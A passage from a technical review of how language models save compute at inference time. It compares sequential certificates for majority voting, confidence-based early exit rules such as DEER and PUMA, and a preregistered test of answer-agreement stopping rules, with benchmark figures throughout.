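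$$(1+\lambda)^{N_{\text{target}}}(1-\lambda)^{N_{\text{runner-up}}}$$

where $N$ counts votes. With $\lambda = 1/2$, 16 votes against 3 give a wealth of 82. That passes the threshold, which is 60 for a 5% error because CITE splits the permitted error between three possible failures.

The other two failures concern answers that have not appeared yet. An unseen answer could be more probable than the target, so CITE also waits until a lower bound on the target's probability exceeds an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. After 20 samples that upper bound is still 24%, so CITE may not yet be able to certify an answer that has a large lead.

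Singh and Chowdhury's test, E-RWSC, certifies that the model gives a particular answer more than half the time. Wald's test can't guarantee this here because the leading answer can change during sampling, which changes the hypotheses being tested. E-RWSC keeps separate wealth for every answer that appears and raises the threshold for those that appear later, so the operator doesn't have to choose a candidate in advance. The stakes also draw on a reward model, a second model trained to score the quality of responses. A poor reward model delays the certificate but does not invalidate it, because the average multiplier stays at or below 1 for any stake.

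Singh and Chowdhury compared the methods on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, allowing a 10% error and up to 512 samples per question. They included ConSol, which applies Wald's test to the top two answers but has no valid guarantee.

| Method | What it certifies | Average samples | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on certified answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reward-weighted vote | nothing | 512 | 77.8% | – |
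| MMC | the leader is most frequent, or has a majority | 217.8 | 77.4% | 88.9% |
| CITE | a chosen answer is the most frequent | 124.9 | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| E-RWSC | an answer has a majority | 196.1 | 78.0% | 94.5% |
| ConSol | nothing | 12.3 | 74.8% | – |

All three certificates roughly match the full vote with less than half the samples. E-RWSC was 94.5% accurate on the questions it certified, compared with 83.7% for CITE, but it certified only 65.2% of the questions, while CITE certified 85.8%. A test that requires a majority leaves out more of the doubtful cases. The figures imply an accuracy of about 47% on the questions that E-RWSC did not certify, so a missing certificate is a useful warning.

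The guarantee requires many samples. ConSol drew one sixteenth as many samples as E-RWSC and lost 3.2 points of accuracy. An operator who only wants an answer with little compute might reasonably accept that loss. With a limit of 24 samples, E-RWSC drew 15.6 on average and answered 74.4% of questions correctly, while CITE drew 21.7 and answered 75.4% correctly, a difference of five questions.

Huang and colleagues reduce the number of samples by using more information from each one. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to every option at the end of its trace. The vote counts only one option drawn from those probabilities, while their method uses all of them to decide when to stop sampling. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, it needed 46% to 96% fewer traces than stopping rules that use only the answers.

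That gain depends on the model still being somewhat uncertain when a trace ends. If every trace ends with nearly all the probability on one option, the probabilities add no information to the vote, and Huang and colleagues prove that the advantage disappears. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A model that is already nearly certain of its answer after long reasoning would probably gain less.

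### A certified answer can be wrong

The 94.5% accuracy means that about 18 of the 326 answers E-RWSC certified were wrong. These errors occurred because the model gave the same wrong answer most of the time, not because E-RWSC misidentified the majority. When Singh and Chowdhury checked certified answers against all 512 samples, every one had a majority, at every permitted error up to 40%.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) expresses this with a margin, $\Delta$, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong one. If $\Delta$ is positive and the model has $m$ possible answers, a vote of $b$ samples is wrong with probability at most

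$$(m-1)\,e^{-b\Delta^2/2}$$

With two possible answers and a margin of 0.4, 40 samples bring this bound down to 4%. If $\Delta$ is negative, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. The operator can't tell which case applies, because calculating $\Delta$ requires knowing the right answer.

How often this happens depends on how often a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, because a vote can filter out errors only when they differ. For *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew 74,944 samples from eight open models on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. The main comparison used Qwen3 at two sizes, with reasoning switched on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the result.

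For each question with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples give the same answer. Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51%. Several of the individual differences are within sampling error, so the evidence is mainly that all ten are in the same direction. Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The chance rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

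A model can often be wrong even when most of its samples agree. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Each run had 50 samples, and 80% agreement among 50 samples would raise the wealth in a betting test into the thousands. The exact error rate is uncertain because students on a graduate course collected the data with their own prompts and did not record the model versions.

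Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data and new samples to study why a model's runs agree on a wrong answer. They used some of the runs to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer to a question. They then simulated independent votes at those frequencies and compared how strongly they agreed with how strongly other runs agreed when the majority was wrong. For five open models, on both GPQA and AIME, the simulated votes agreed with each other about as strongly as the real votes did.

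Those models' samples thus behaved much like the independent draws that a certificate assumes. Their wrong majorities came from a stable preference for a wrong answer, which a valid certificate would confirm. For the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The rest may come from how Ding's students collected the data, because a simulation that let preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the difference on AIME. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification".

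### One question or a whole workload

A certificate for one answer also doesn't show that the model is reliable on other questions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, distinguish realized reliability from population reliability. Realized reliability is whether the model gives this answer to this question more than half the time, and population reliability is an average over the questions the system receives. If the operator samples answers to one question independently, a betting certificate controls the error of the realized claim exactly, but not the error of the population claim.

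More samples per question do little to close that gap. Samples of the same question share its difficulty, which makes them correlated when the operator pools results across questions. If that correlation is $\rho$, then $n$ samples of one question tell the operator as much about the average as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. However large $n$ becomes, this never exceeds $1/\rho$.

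Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured the effect with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 150 AIME problems, using 30 samples each. The first ten samples determined the leading answer, and the other 20 tested it. The correlation was 0.48, so 30 samples of one problem were worth about two independent samples. On average, the leading answer received only 42.5% of the later votes. Still, certificates with a permitted error of 5% succeeded on 24% of the problems, all ones where the model's answers agreed strongly.

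Nothing suggests that these certificates were wrong about their own problems, and none appeared on the 101 problems where the leading answer received half the later votes or fewer. However, they do not show that the model usually agrees with itself on AIME. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe test that claim by placing one bet per problem instead of one per sample, and the model was not certified. Even if it had been, that would have shown agreement rather than accuracy, and the most common answer was right on only 38% of the problems.

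The same distinction can affect a single question. To save compute, an operator may let many traces branch from one shared opening. The traces are then independent only given that opening, and a certificate covers the answers that follow from it, not those the model would give if it started afresh. A bad opening can push every branch toward a wrong answer, much as the software fault in the earlier example duplicated votes. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe did not measure the size of this effect in practice.

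### How often the majority is right

One argument for voting is that majority answers are usually right, and results on easier problems support this. In the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, the most common answer was right on 97% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Certified answers on MATH-500 were right 94.5% of the time, although this figure covers only questions on which the model had a clear majority.

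In Althoubi's data, reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, which hurts voting, but also less common, which helps it. Across the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on an average of 36.9% of questions without reasoning and 13.6% with it. On questions where most samples were right, the vote was wrong at most 0.2% of the time. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

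This defends the average result well, but it helps little on the remaining 13.6% of questions, where more sampling seldom changes the outcome. When only a minority of a reasoning model's samples were right, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time.

Varying the kind of sample may help more than drawing more samples of the same kind. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) alternates between reasoning in prose and writing a program that computes the answer. Prose is prone to arithmetic slips, while programs are prone to errors in setting up the problem, so the two are less likely to contain the same mistake. When sampling stopped at the first agreement, 78.6% of tasks needed only two samples.

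Saparkhan and colleagues also report that an answer on which the two kinds agree is "safe" at least 99% of the time, meaning that it is right or that a full vote would also have been wrong. Like a low lost-correct risk, this figure shows that stopping early rarely loses a right answer, but not that 99% of the answers are right.

### Adding confidence to the votes

A vote gives every sample equal weight, even if the model was far surer of some than of others. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns each sample $t$ a confidence $C_t$ and keeps a score for each of the $K$ possible answers. Each sample multiplies the score of its own answer by $C_t$ and every other score by $(1-C_t)/(K-1)$. The operator scales the scores to add up to 1 and stops sampling when the highest passes a threshold.

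This can overturn a majority. For example, with three possible answers, A might have two samples at a confidence of 0.6 and B one at 0.95. The score for A is $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.025 = 0.009$, and for B it is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.038$. The third answer scores 0.001, so B has 79% of the total. If the confidence scores were correct probabilities and the method's other assumptions held, B would be the right choice, and a threshold of $\gamma$ would limit the chance of error to $1-\gamma$. With ordinary confidence scores, Aghazadeh and colleagues treat the threshold only as a way to trade accuracy against the number of samples.

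They tested CGES on five benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter models and at most 16 samples per question. Among the versions that needed no reward model, the one that used the fewest samples averaged 6.7 per question, with accuracy within 0.4 points of a full vote. Most of that reduction is possible without confidence scores, since the 2023 Beta rule averaged 8.6 samples in the same experiment with almost identical accuracy. CGES gained most on the 2024 AIME, where it used 5.6 samples against 9.8 for the Beta rule, but that contest has only 30 problems. On GPQA, where the confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, CGES still used 12.4 samples and lost about two points of accuracy relative to the full vote.

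Confidence appears more useful for saving samples than for correcting errors. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

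The meaning of a confidence score can reverse within one model. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer from Qwen3-8B was right. A higher probability on the answer's tokens raised the predicted chance that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. One possible explanation is that the model has already committed to an answer during its reasoning, so the final probabilities measure how firm that commitment is.

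## Stopping one line of reasoning when a trial answer looks confident

Voting requires several complete traces for each question, but an operator can also save tokens within a single trace. The operator asks the model for a trial answer now and then, and ends the reasoning once the model gives that answer a high enough probability. Later papers usually compare such rules with DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues presented in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (ICLR 2026). DEER needs access to the model's token probabilities but no training.

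### How DEER decides when to stop

Reasoning models often write "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" when they finish one line of thought and go back to check it or try another. DEER uses such words as checkpoints, so the number of checkpoints depends on how often a model writes them. The main experiments in the first version of the DEER paper (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) used only "Wait". *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) reports only about four uses of "Wait" per trace in Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, but more than 20 in three other model families.

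At each checkpoint, the software running the model replaces "Wait" with a prompt that announces the final answer and opens a box for it. The model fills in the box, which gives the trial answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the 2025 version defines confidence as

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_i(v)$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $i$. The model writes the most probable token each time, so $C$ is the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

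If $C$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the software deletes the trial answer and the model continues from the checkpoint. On one problem about infinite sums, this shortened the response from more than 5,000 tokens to 1,037 without changing the final answer.

An average can hide doubt about a single token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 1 and the tenth 0.55. The average is 0.955, so DEER stops, although the model gives the whole answer a probability of only 0.55. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of 0.55, is 0.942, below the threshold. But the geometric mean can also hide doubt when the answer is longer. If the model gives 19 of 20 tokens a probability of 1 and the other 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.955, above the threshold.

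Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were overconfident. For those models, the code release, *DEER* (2025), uses the geometric mean and also requires the model to end its thinking on its own after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. Stopping on confidence alone was less accurate than ignoring confidence and stopping whenever the model ended its thinking after a trial answer. Some of DEER's reliability on Qwen3 therefore seems to come from a stopping habit the model learned in training.

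### What DEER saves and what it loses

Yang and colleagues report that, across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, DEER shortened traces by an average of 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. The accuracy gains are net of losses, since stopping early corrected some answers and made others wrong. The 2025 version gives enough detail to separate the two effects in a few cases.

| | DeepSeek 7B on MATH-500 | DeepSeek 14B on GPQA |
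| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 500 | 198 |
| Right with full reasoning | 430 | 103 |
| Right with DEER | 437 | 104 |
| Right with at least one of them | 461 | 129 |
| Lost by stopping | 24 (4.8%) | 25 (12.6%) |
| Rescued by stopping | 31 (6.2%) | 26 (13.1%) |

On GPQA, the model with DEER missed about a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly without DEER, but overall accuracy rose by half a percentage point because slightly more answers changed from wrong to right. Some of those corrections were probably luck, since GPQA is multiple-choice and a changed answer has a fair chance of being right.

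Results on programming tasks conflict. The 2025 version reports that, with a threshold of 0.97, responses to HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, became 62.7% shorter and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. When Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues ran DEER on Nemotron-Nano-8B, an open model from Nvidia, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.1% on HumanEval and from 44.2% to 17.4% on LiveCodeBench, a harder set. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found a much smaller loss for the same model on LiveCodeBench, from 60.2% to 52.6%. The experiments used different settings, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Yang and colleagues had already identified a likely cause, which is that programs contain many formulaic tokens with probabilities close to 1, so the few tokens that matter have little effect on the measured confidence.

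The 2025 version reports that DEER shortened responses by an average of 31% to 43% on four DeepSeek models. These figures count only the words in the model's response, which excludes the discarded trial answers. Yang and colleagues measured waiting time separately and found that it fell by 43.4% to 47.3% on two sets of mathematics problems.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* repeated the test and counted every generated token. On MATH-500, DEER still saved 39.6% of tokens with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On GPQA, DEER used 17.4% more tokens than full reasoning with that model, and more than four times as many with Nemotron. DEER was also slower than full reasoning on both DeepSeek models for which the paper reports timings. Frequent checks are most wasteful on questions where confidence never reaches the threshold, because the model generates every trial answer and still reasons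 to the end.

### Reading one token, a history or the activations

A cheaper signal needs only the probabilities for a single token. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, insert the end-of-thinking marker after each line of reasoning and measure the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it is evenly split between two. The software never generates the rest of the answer. It keeps a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$ of the entropy, and updates both after every line:

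$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(H-M)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, reasoning can stop once $V$ falls below a threshold, but not before the 20th line. On MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, this saved 13% to 21% of tokens without reducing accuracy.

EAT stops when the entropy settles, whether at a high or low value. It can therefore end a trace while the model is still undecided, whereas DEER would let the model continue. The operator can also compute the entropy with a small second model that reads the main model's trace. This helps when a provider withholds token probabilities but still shows the trace.

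CoDE-Stop (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026, *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*) uses the history of the confidence score to decide when to stop. With Qwen3-4B on AIME, traces that ended in a right answer averaged about 12,000 tokens, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged more than 25,000. Confidence tended to rise in both kinds of trace, so a high score late in a trace was weaker evidence of a right answer than a high score early on. CoDE-Stop therefore starts with a threshold of 0.9 and raises it over the first two checkpoints.

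It also stops traces that seem to be going nowhere. Let $c_i$ be the confidence at checkpoint $i$ and $T_i$ the number of tokens up to that point. A checkpoint counts as unstable if $2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$. The left side extends the latest change in confidence one step ahead, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.4 and counts, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7 and doesn't. At checkpoint $k$, the instability score is

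$$D_k = \sum_{i \le k,\ i\ \text{unstable}} \left(\log\frac{T_k}{T_i} + 1\right)$$

and reasoning stops when $D_k$ reaches a limit. An unstable checkpoint at 1,000 tokens adds 1 to the score at first and 3.1 by the time the trace reaches 8,000 tokens.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues report using 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, counting the tokens used for trial answers. Much of the instability score measures length. When they rescaled the weights to add up to one, nearly all the savings disappeared. They also adjusted the limit for each benchmark to its average trace length. An operator who receives a mix of easy and hard questions can't adjust it as precisely, and a limit that suits the easy ones could stop the model on a hard question where it would have recovered.

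A classifier that reads a model's hidden states can be used to decide when to stop, without a trial answer or a second model. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a classifier estimated the probability that an intermediate answer was right, and its estimates were calibrated well enough that the researchers compared them directly with a stopping threshold. In *Reasoning Theater*, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and kept 97% of performance. Many MMLU questions test recall, so the saving may be smaller on problems that require long calculations.

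In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues aim to learn the exit point, where cutting the trace leaves performance almost unchanged. If the model has settled on a wrong answer, a classifier trained to detect the exit point should stop the reasoning, while one trained to detect correctness should let it continue. Stopping there doesn't add to the risk of losing a correct answer, because the model would have kept the wrong one anyway.

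### How often the first confident answer is wrong

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* examined what happens when an operator trusts the first confident trial answer. The researchers took complete traces from five models on five benchmarks and forced a trial answer after every step, which was usually a paragraph or a few short ones. They then found the first answer in each trace whose confidence exceeded 0.95.

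| Benchmark | First confident answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 27.9% |
| GPQA | 38.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.6% |
| Average | 44.4% |

In 42.4% of these failures, the full trace reached the right answer, so the stop would have been premature. Multiplying the two averages suggests that roughly 19% of the confident stops would have lost a right answer, while another 25% would have returned a wrong answer where the full trace was also wrong. The share of failures that were premature stops was highest, at 57.4%, for Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the five models. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, no threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 was both safe and efficient on OlympiadBench or GPQA.

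These rates don't describe DEER as Yang and colleagues designed it. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model's first confident answer was wrong 31.9% of the time in this analysis. When the same researchers ran DEER on that model and benchmark, 9.4% of its final answers were wrong, slightly fewer than with full reasoning. The most obvious difference is when the trial answers are taken. DEER takes one when the model writes "Wait", which tends to happen after it reaches some result, whereas the analysis took them after ordinary steps, which may end in the middle of a calculation.

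More frequent checks also create more chances to stop on a wrong answer. If a wrong trial answer had a 2% chance of passing the threshold at each check, and the checks were independent, the chance of stopping on a wrong answer would be 26% within 15 checks and 64% within 50. Checks on a single trace are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

Yang and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. With the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they tried "Alternatively" instead of "Wait" as the checkpoint word, which gave about a third as many checkpoints. Average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, and the saving fell from 43% to 31%.

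### Why a confidence score is not a likelihood ratio

Wald's test tolerates any number of checks because each observation adds a known amount of evidence. For a confidence reading $c_t$, that evidence would be the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(c_t \mid \text{right},\, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})}{\Pr(c_t \mid \text{wrong},\, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})}$$

The score is the probability that the model assigns to its own words, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose 80% of right trial answers and 40% of wrong ones score above 0.95. A score above 0.95 then doubles the odds that the answer is right. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the chance of being right rises from 50% to 67%, well short of 95%.

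Further readings from the same trace may add little evidence. Suppose the next two are also above 0.95. If all three readings were independent, the odds would double twice more, to 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of being right. But trial answers from one trace build on the same earlier reasoning, so a mistake in an early equation that made the first answer confidently wrong is still there for the second and third. If the first reading completely determines the next two, they add no evidence and the chance stays at 67%.

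The other problem is that nobody fitted the score to predict whether the answer would be right if the reasoning stopped now, which is what matters to the operator. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues say they don't treat token probability as a calibrated chance of being right. They checked the trial answer before every "Wait" in 480 traces that Nemotron wrote on the 2024 AIME. Higher confidence went with more correct answers, but it was even more closely related to whether the trial answer matched the model's final answer. The score is therefore a better indicator of whether the model has settled on an answer than of whether that answer is right.

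They also measured how much accuracy the model gained by reasoning past a trial answer. The gain was 1 if this turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average gain was large at low confidence and small at high confidence, which seems to contradict the many premature stops reported in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*.

Both results can be true because they average over different moments. Once a model has settled on an answer, it may pass many more checkpoints at high confidence. After its confidence first reached 0.95, Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens. Those later checkpoints count towards the average for high confidence, and continuing from them changes little. A stopping rule never reaches them because it stops at the first high reading, when the model has had the least time to find a mistake.

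A hidden-state classifier avoids part of this problem because it learns to predict whether an answer is correct. But training and checking it on every intermediate answer in complete traces can still leave it miscalibrated at the moment of stopping, like the score in the earlier 200-question example.

### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes a rule called PUMA, under which the software prompts for a trial answer only after the reasoning has become redundant. A small language model, separate from the reasoning model, converts each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning. The software compares each vector with the previous step's and marks the step as redundant if their similarity exceeds 0.35, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

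The researchers trained this detector on about 700,000 examples, in which other language models had labelled steps as new or redundant, or had rewritten new steps to make them redundant. In a held-out test, redundant pairs had an average similarity of 0.33, against 0.18 for pairs in which the second step added something, so the threshold is not as low as it looks. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector classified about 92% of held-out cases correctly and wrongly marked as redundant about 6% of the steps that added something. Missing a redundant step mainly adds tokens rather than reducing accuracy.

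At the first redundant step, PUMA prompts the model for a trial answer and records its confidence. It does so again at the next redundant step, and stops the reasoning if the first confidence was above 0.98, the two answers match, and the confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03. As a fallback for traces that keep repeating themselves, a run of redundant steps after step 50 can end the reasoning without such a confirmed answer, provided that some earlier trial answer had a confidence of at least 0.8.

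PUMA still relies heavily on confidence. Removing the confidence requirement lowered accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 6.5 points. Removing the redundancy detector, so that PUMA checked answers at every step, lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and more than tripled the number of trial answers. The fallback provided about a third of the token savings. In more than half of the traces it ended, the model would also have got the answer wrong with full reasoning.

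The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks and the change in total tokens, including those for trial answers.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | PUMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 7B | 58.0% | 57.9%, 21.5% fewer tokens | 60.2%, 35.6% fewer tokens |
| Nemotron 8B | 64.3% | 61.2%, 30.7% more tokens | 64.7%, 20.1% fewer tokens |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.7% | 81.3%, 22.4% fewer tokens | 82.5%, 28.2% fewer tokens |

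PUMA clearly saved tokens, and it also reduced waiting time. Full reasoning took 1.40 times as long as PUMA with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 1.28 times as long with the 14-billion-parameter one.

The gain in accuracy is doubtful. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, although each AIME set has only 30 problems and OlympiadBench has more than 600. Most of PUMA's gains came from AIME 2024. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.7 points below that of full reasoning. If every question counted equally, PUMA would have lost between half a point and one point with each of the three models, and DEER would have been more accurate than PUMA with DeepSeek and Qwen3, though not with Nemotron. PUMA therefore appears to save more tokens than DEER, but with slightly lower accuracy than full reasoning.

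### Training a model to predict its own confidence

In September 2026, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues used the same kind of confidence score to train models instead of stopping them early. Their method, ConfSFT, lets a model reason to the end on practice problems. At selected points where the model writes "Wait", the software copies the trace so far, forces a trial answer, and computes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, rounded up to a multiple of 2%. The researchers then add a phrase about the model's confidence in its answer so far to the end of the copied trace, and train the model to predict that percentage next.

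The training objective covers only the percentage and doesn't reward short traces. The procedure doesn't use the right answers either. Afterwards, the model answers questions normally, with no trial answers, threshold or stopping rule. Even so, after training on 600 AIME problems, four models used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across mathematics, science and programming. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant, and average accuracy stayed within about one point of the original model's.

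| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fewer tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% | 70.8% | 11.1% |

To test whether the confidence labels mattered, the researchers repeated the training on Gemma and Nemotron with other labels. When they shuffled the percentages among the examples, the savings disappeared. With labels that stated whether each trial answer was right, Gemma used 5.9% more tokens than before, and Nemotron used only 2.9% fewer. The real confidence labels saved 11.7% for Gemma and 9.7% for Nemotron in this comparison. So the models saved more by learning how committed they were to an answer than by learning whether it was correct, although it isn't clear why either kind of training should shorten a trace.

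Confidence training avoids the two main practical problems of DEER, the tokens used on trial answers and the choice of a threshold, but it doesn't make the confidence score calibrated. The models got better at predicting their own token probabilities, so a model that gives a wrong answer high probability would learn to predict high confidence in it. If a model trained this way stops too soon, the operator has no threshold to raise and would have to retrain it or go back to the original.

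## A preregistered test of stopping when answers agree

An operator who can't see a model's token probabilities, or doesn't trust them, can use an agreement rule, which stops the model's reasoning once enough trial answers match. The researchers who proposed such rules reported large savings with little or no loss of accuracy. In September 2026, Mo, Zhao and Geng tested 3,520 agreement rules in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* against accuracy and token limits they had set beforehand, and none of the rules met them.

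### What the rules' inventors reported

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, presented Dynasor, a system that runs reasoning models and divides computing power among requests. It does this with a certainty score called Certaindex. At regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, the software adds the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and opens a box for the model to fill in. For a single trace, the score is the share of the last $w$ trial answers that match the newest one, $y_k$:

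$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

Each match adds 1 to the sum, so the answers 12, 15, 15 and 15 score 0.75. Reasoning stops when the score reaches a threshold. Trial answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm" don't count towards agreement.

Fu and colleagues report that this saved 11% to 29% of tokens on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with a uniform token budget that reached the same accuracy. They varied both the interval and the number of matching answers required. Their larger figure, up to 50%, comes from methods that generate several traces, which Mo and colleagues did not test.

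They also prove that a trial answer that stays the same for long enough converges to the answer the full trace would give. But the proof assumes that once the distribution of answers has stayed the same for long enough, it never changes again, and whether it will change is most of what an operator would want to know.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, ask the model for a trial answer after every sentence and stop after ten identical answers in a row. They highlight NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning. On it, the rule cut token use by 45% for QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0%. In their own tests on harder mathematics, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 91% to 55% on 100 problems from MATH-500, and from 73.3% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME.

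In *Settle* (2026), between 84% and 88% of traces on MATH-500 reached a right answer before the end and kept it at every later check, so stopping early could have saved computation. The typical such trace reached that answer 19% to 32% of the way through. Identifying that point required the rest of the trace and the answer key, which a stopping rule doesn't have.

### Frozen traces and fixed limits

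Mo and colleagues first generated and saved one complete reasoning trace for each combination of problem and seed (the number that fixes the random choices in sampling). They then took trial answers from copies of the saved text, as often as every 64 tokens. This let them test every stopping rule on the same traces, and no rule could change the reasoning.

If the full trace has $B$ tokens and a rule stops it at token $s$ after spending $p$ tokens on trial answers, the net saving is

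$$\frac{B - s - p}{B}$$

Suppose a rule stops a 4,000-token trace at token 3,000, after 46 trial answers of 10 tokens each. The reasoning is 25% shorter, but the trial answers add 460 tokens, so the net saving is only 13.5%. The formula leaves out the computation needed to reread the trace at each check. The software can avoid most of this by storing earlier computations, but without that storage, the fixed schedules would reread 11 to 53 times as many tokens as the full traces contain.

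The main test used two models, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3-8B, on three sets of competition problems (MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024), with three seeds each, for a total of 18 combinations. The researchers split the problems into 60% for training, 20% for development, where they chose a rule, and 20% for testing, where they confirmed the choice.

The 3,520 rules differ mainly in the number of recent trial answers they use (the window, which ranged from 1 to 30) and the share of those answers that must agree (60%, 80% or all). They also differ in how often they check, how many tokens must pass before they can stop the reasoning, and whether they ignore hesitant or oddly formatted answers.

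To pass, a rule had to meet all the conditions of at least one of three gates on the development split. The researchers averaged accuracy and savings over the 18 combinations, weighting each combination equally.

| Gate | Largest accuracy loss | Smallest net saving | Combinations in which the rule must save tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
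| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

"Preregistered" here means that the researchers wrote the gates and rules for the evaluations into a protocol file and recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, before running those evaluations. They did not deposit the protocol with an outside registry.

### No agreement rule passed

Only 40 of the 3,520 rules kept the accuracy loss within one point, and the best of them saved 0.2% of tokens. Not counting the tokens used for trial answers raised that to 2.1%, still far below 10%. The researchers ran the same test at 14 thresholds on DEER, which stops based on the model's confidence in a trial answer, and it passed all three gates.

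| Gate | Smallest loss by an agreement rule that saved enough | DEER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 2.7 points | 0.3 points lost, 28.2% saved |
| Balanced | 6.2 points | 1.0 points lost, 29.6% saved |
| Token-efficient | 11.8 points | 2.8 points lost, 31.9% saved |

One sentence in the paper's appendix says that the conservative gate was empty for DEER too, but the paper's results tables contradict it.

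DEER's success depended on a strict threshold. It passed with thresholds from 0.97 to 0.995. At 0.95, its usual setting, it lost 5.9 points and would have failed every gate.

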